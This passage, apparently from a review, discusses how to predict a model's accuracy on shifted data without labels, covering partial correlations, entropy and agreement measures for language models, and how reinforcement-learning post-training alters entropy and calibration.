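Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, use this approach with language models. They ask whether success on one shifted test set goes with success on another, and they expect a plain correlation to reflect mostly in-distribution accuracy. They therefore predict accuracy on each shifted set from in-distribution accuracy and correlate the residuals. They fit flexible curves for the predictions, though straight lines gave similar results. They also compare the same model at different stages of training, so that differences in size and pretraining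 between models cannot produce a correlation.

A measure with a lower plain correlation can be the more useful addition. Suppose in-distribution accuracy has a correlation of 0.80 with out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy | Correlation with in-distribution accuracy | Partial correlation | Correlation of the best combined prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
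| X | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

X has the higher correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy, but that correlation is exactly what we would expect from X's link with in-distribution accuracy (0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72). Y has a lower correlation but considerably improves the prediction when added to in-distribution accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found a real case like X when they tested error on corrupted source images as a predictor. They remark that, from its correlation alone, they would have been tempted to think it worth the extra computation.

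Source entropy in the 2021 survey also resembles X. On RotatedMNIST, its correlation with in-distribution error would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.64 with out-of-distribution error (0.857 × 0.744). Its average correlation with out-of-distribution error over all three data sets was 0.598.

Whether target entropy adds information beyond in-distribution error depends on how closely the two are correlated, which the survey's main results do not include. Given the published average correlations of 0.734 for entropy and 0.712 for in-distribution error, entropy's partial correlation, controlling for in-distribution error, would be about 0.78 if the two predictors had a correlation of 0.3, and about 0.30 if they had a correlation of 0.9. The gain from entropy in the joint regression suggests that it adds some information, but the test sets are pooled, so the calculation would have to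 be repeated within each set.

A measure can have a positive partial correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, without containing any information about the shift. Suppose the measure and both accuracies each have a correlation of 0.9 with a network's general quality, and are otherwise unrelated. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.81, and the partial correlation is 0.45. The measure helps because it provides a second, independent estimate of quality. If in-distribution accuracy is imprecise only because there are few held-out images, testing on more images would help in the same way.

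### What a fair comparison would report

A comparison designed to tell a hospital which predictor to use would apply every predictor to the same networks and report the following:

- **Baselines.** In-distribution accuracy, mean entropy and mean confidence should appear beside the newer methods. Differences between two correlations need a test that allows for their sharing the same networks. Mahbub and Biswas ran such a test and found no significant difference between STAMP and source AUROC on three hospital data sets, although 44 networks may be too few to detect a moderate one.
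- **A separate ρ for each target set.** The worst results matter as much as the average, because a user doesn't know which kind of shift to expect. Rankings of test sets for a fixed network belong in a separate table.
- **Partial correlations.** Researchers should compute these within each target set, controlling for in-distribution accuracy.
- **Uncertainty that allows for related networks.** One way to do this is to resample whole families of networks instead of individual ones.
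- **Choices fixed in advance.** Researchers should settle the sign of each measure, its temperature and any other settings on different data sets from those used for the final test.
- **The accuracy of the selected network.** If one predictor picks a network with 84% accuracy and another picks one with 83%, a large difference in their correlations may matter little to the hospital. The best available network and the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy provide natural points of comparison.

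Yu and colleagues have released the networks and code for ODP-Bench, so other researchers could add the missing baselines without retraining the 1,444 networks.

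## Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on in-distribution accuracy and mean entropy comes from image classifiers. Few studies have tested either predictor directly on language models, and there seems to be no language-model counterpart to the 2021 survey. A hospital that wants a language model to answer questions about patient records faces the same problem if it has the records but no checked answers.

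In-distribution accuracy is harder to define for language models. Developers rarely disclose all the text they use for pretraining, so an outsider can't hold back a sample of it or tell how much the patient records differ from it. The usual substitute is accuracy on a benchmark, a published set of questions with known answers. If one model solves 90% of a set of school maths problems and another solves 70%, the hospital might expect the first to do better on its records too. The score can mislead if the pretraining text contained the benchmark's questions, because the model may have memorised the answers.

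### Tokens, answers and meanings

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Mean token entropy is the average over the T positions of an answer:

mean token entropy = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of one half each as the capital of Australia. If it answers with the name alone, as one token, its mean token entropy is 0.69. If it writes a ten-token sentence and is certain of the other nine tokens, the mean is 0.07, although it is just as unsure of the capital.

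*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds high token entropy at words that connect the steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks or corrects its own work. High token entropy therefore need not mean doubt about the answer, and a model that checks its answers could have a higher mean token entropy than a less accurate model that checks less.

One can also compute entropy over whole answers. If a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its answer entropy is 0.94. Answer entropy of this kind is the closest equivalent of a classifier's entropy. For free text, one samples several answers and uses the share of each as its probability, but then "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as different answers.

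Semantic entropy is calculated after grouping the sampled answers by meaning. If four of five answers name Canberra in different words and one names Sydney, the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. Counting each wording separately would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples. Semantic entropy can also detect uncertainty that token entropy misses, because a model may be confident about each token it writes but uncertain about the overall meaning of its answer (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026). Its drawback is that it requires generating several answers to every question.

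### Accuracy on other data

When developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a labelled data set, they can measure in-distribution accuracy in the usual way, on a part of the set held back from training. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters. For one task, the models learned to find the answers to questions in Wikipedia passages, and the target data came from other sources, such as Reddit and Amazon reviews. For another, they learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the target data were a different collection of sentence pairs, SNLI.

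Language models built on different pretrained networks all lay on the same line relating source to target performance, which is good evidence for in-distribution accuracy as a predictor. Image models with different pretraining, by contrast, can follow different lines. Saxena and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the language models' pretraining texts were more alike.

Agreement between the models also gave good estimates of the line without target labels. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 5% on a score of 60% is 3 points. On the question-answering sets, the confidence methods estimated the share of exact matches, because confidence has no simple counterpart for the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

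| Target data | Agreement (ALine-S) | ATC | DoC | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 3.48 | 19.06 | 9.18 | 30.94 |
| Amazon reviews | 4.93 | 24.35 | 7.31 | 34.93 |
| New York Times | 1.75 | 4.01 | 2.80 | 25.96 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.58 | 5.18 | 7.50 | 25.96 |
| SNLI | 2.10 | 6.30 | 8.40 | 3.80 |

The models have to differ enough for this to work. ALine-D, the other agreement method, was tested with copies of one GPT-2 model. Its error on Reddit was 3.5% when each copy started with a different random last layer, 9.6% when only the order of the training data differed, and 13.9% when each copy was trained on a different tenth of the data. Lightly fine-tuned copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often on the target data. The source of variation mattered less when the models generated answers instead of selecting them from the passage.

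Saxena and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining, without fine-tuning. Performance on one question-answering set was only weakly related to performance on another, and agreement did not help predict it either. This result matters because most people use language models without fine-tuning them on the task, but it concerns only one model.

Other researchers predict a model's benchmark scores from its other scores and the models from which its developers derived it. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) reports that, among models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.719 for the best such method and 0.367 for a simple average of related models' scores. These methods use other models' graded results on the same benchmark, and the hospital has no such results for its own records.

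### Estimating benchmark accuracy from entropy

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) test entropy most directly, in *Entropy Sentinel*. They ran nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten maths and science benchmarks and computed the entropy at each token position from the 20 most probable tokens. They then trained a random forest to predict whether an answer was right from ten statistics of these entropies, using labelled answers from GSM8K (school problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). They averaged the predicted probabilities to estimate accuracy on each of the other eight benchmarks.

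The mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, and the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.83 to 0.99. The benchmarks range from school maths to university science. This wide range of difficulty inflates the correlation, so the mean absolute error is more informative.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also applied ATC to single statistics. The table gives the median error, in percentage points, over the nine models for different choices of labelled benchmarks.

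| Method | All choices | GSM8K and OlympiadBench | MATH and SciBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATC with highest token entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| ATC with standard deviation of token entropy | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Random forest with ten statistics | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| ATC with mean token entropy | 15 | 14 | 17 |

Mean entropy had almost twice the error of the highest token entropy. Averaging may explain this, since one uncertain step can make a long solution wrong but barely raise the mean if the model is certain of almost every other token. The highest entropy also tends to be higher in longer answers, and harder problems probably get longer answers, so length may explain some of its success.

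The choice of labelled data mattered more than the type of classifier. The median error for every model was 20 to 27 points with one labelled benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four. Labelled sets of medium difficulty worked best, probably because they contain plenty of both right and wrong answers.

Results on open-ended requests were less consistent. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, score the quality of responses to real chat requests in 11 categories. They predicted each category's score after training on the other ten. For four of the nine models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and with only 11 categories, none of these five values is clearly different from zero.

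Success on maths did not reliably carry over to chat. For the smaller Ministral model, the correlation was 0.98 on the maths and science benchmarks but −0.22 on the chat requests. The useful statistics also changed. On chat, mean token entropy was among the best, while measures summed over the whole answer did poorly. A statistic chosen on maths problems could therefore be the wrong one for chat.

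### Ranking models by entropy

These tests compare data sets for one model at a time. There is much less evidence on whether entropy can rank models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models and finds that those with lower entropy had higher accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (ρ = −0.80). But the larger models also had lower entropy, so the hospital could have ranked the models by their published sizes without computing entropy. Controlling for the number of parameters reduced the correlation to −0.29. A correlation of that size could easily have arisen by chance, because with eight models the partial correlation for an uninformative measure has a standard deviation of about 0.4.

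### Detecting single wrong answers

Much of the research on entropy in language models is about which individual answers to trust. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) found in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* that right answers had clearly lower entropy than wrong ones in Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but the two distributions largely overlapped in the smallest models. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) likewise reports low-entropy wrong answers from a model with 3 billion parameters.

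A measure that detects single errors well can still give poor estimates of accuracy on whole data sets. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests on three maths benchmarks, the chance that a random wrong answer had higher mean token entropy than a random right one was 73% to 74% for Phi-3.5-mini and 74% to 86% for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet their estimates of benchmark accuracy were off by 15 points for GPT-OSS and only 3 for Phi. Across their main experiments, success at detecting errors was almost unrelated to success at estimating accuracy (R² below 0.1). Averaging over many answers cancels random errors in the individual predictions, but not a bias that they all share.

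### How post-training changes the meaning of entropy

Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token, which favours probabilities that match actual frequencies. Post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant or problem solver, often has a different objective. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

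Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 on each of many questions. The more probable answer is right for 60% of the questions, and the other is right for the rest. If the model samples its answers with these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it can't tell the questions apart, it earns the most reward by always giving the more probable answer. Its accuracy then rises to 60%, its entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero, and its confidence rises to 100%, so a model that was calibrated becomes badly overconfident. Accuracy measured on the most probable answer doesn't change, because that answer was already right 60% of the time.

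Experimental results are consistent with this account. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that larger falls in entropy during such training were associated with worse calibration. Entropy also fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. A model trained this way on maths may therefore have lower entropy on maths problems than on patient records partly because of what its developers rewarded.

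Using labelled data to correct a model's probabilities may not make them reliable on different data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests several corrections on reasoning models. One that used token probabilities worked well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities on a different set of maths problems.

### Entropy and performance during reinforcement learning

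Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed entropy and performance in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as they learned maths or coding. Entropy fell almost to zero while scores rose and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A simple curve described the relation in each run:

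R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on validation problems and H is the mean token entropy. With a = 10 and b = 60, for example, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. No further gain is possible on this curve once entropy is used up, so b − a is the ceiling.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with an approximation for one training step:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

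Here π is the probability of an answer, A is its reward minus the average reward, and η is the learning rate. Entropy falls when probable answers earn more reward and rises when rare answers do. The covariance stayed mostly positive during training.

The curve can predict performance later in a run. When Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 steps for Qwen2.5 models, its average error over the next 200 steps was 0.9 points for maths and 1.2 for coding. This prediction requires labels, because the coefficients depend on the model and the training data, and fitting them takes graded validation answers. Cui and colleagues also measured entropy on the training prompts, so it is closer to source entropy than to target entropy. Within one run, any quantity that changes steadily with training will correlate with performance.

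When two models are trained by different methods, the one with lower entropy can be the less accurate. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page with results from the same project, describes KL-Cov, which limits how much training changes the probabilities of the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. In one comparison, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary training. It also raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.6 to 40.6 for one with 7 billion.

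High entropy is not a reliable sign of quality either. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), maths performance was better when entropy stayed in a stable range than when it collapsed or grew too large. Ranking by entropy, in either direction, cannot capture this pattern.

### Training that minimises entropy

Some researchers use low entropy as the training objective. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the negative of mean token entropy as the only reward, without using correct answers. Its gains seem to conflict with the warnings about entropy collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance.

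As with test-time adaptation of image classifiers, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the more probable answer is usually right. In the example with two answers, accuracy rises if the more probable answer is right for 60% of the questions but falls from 46% to 30% if it is right for only 30%, even though entropy drops to zero in both cases.
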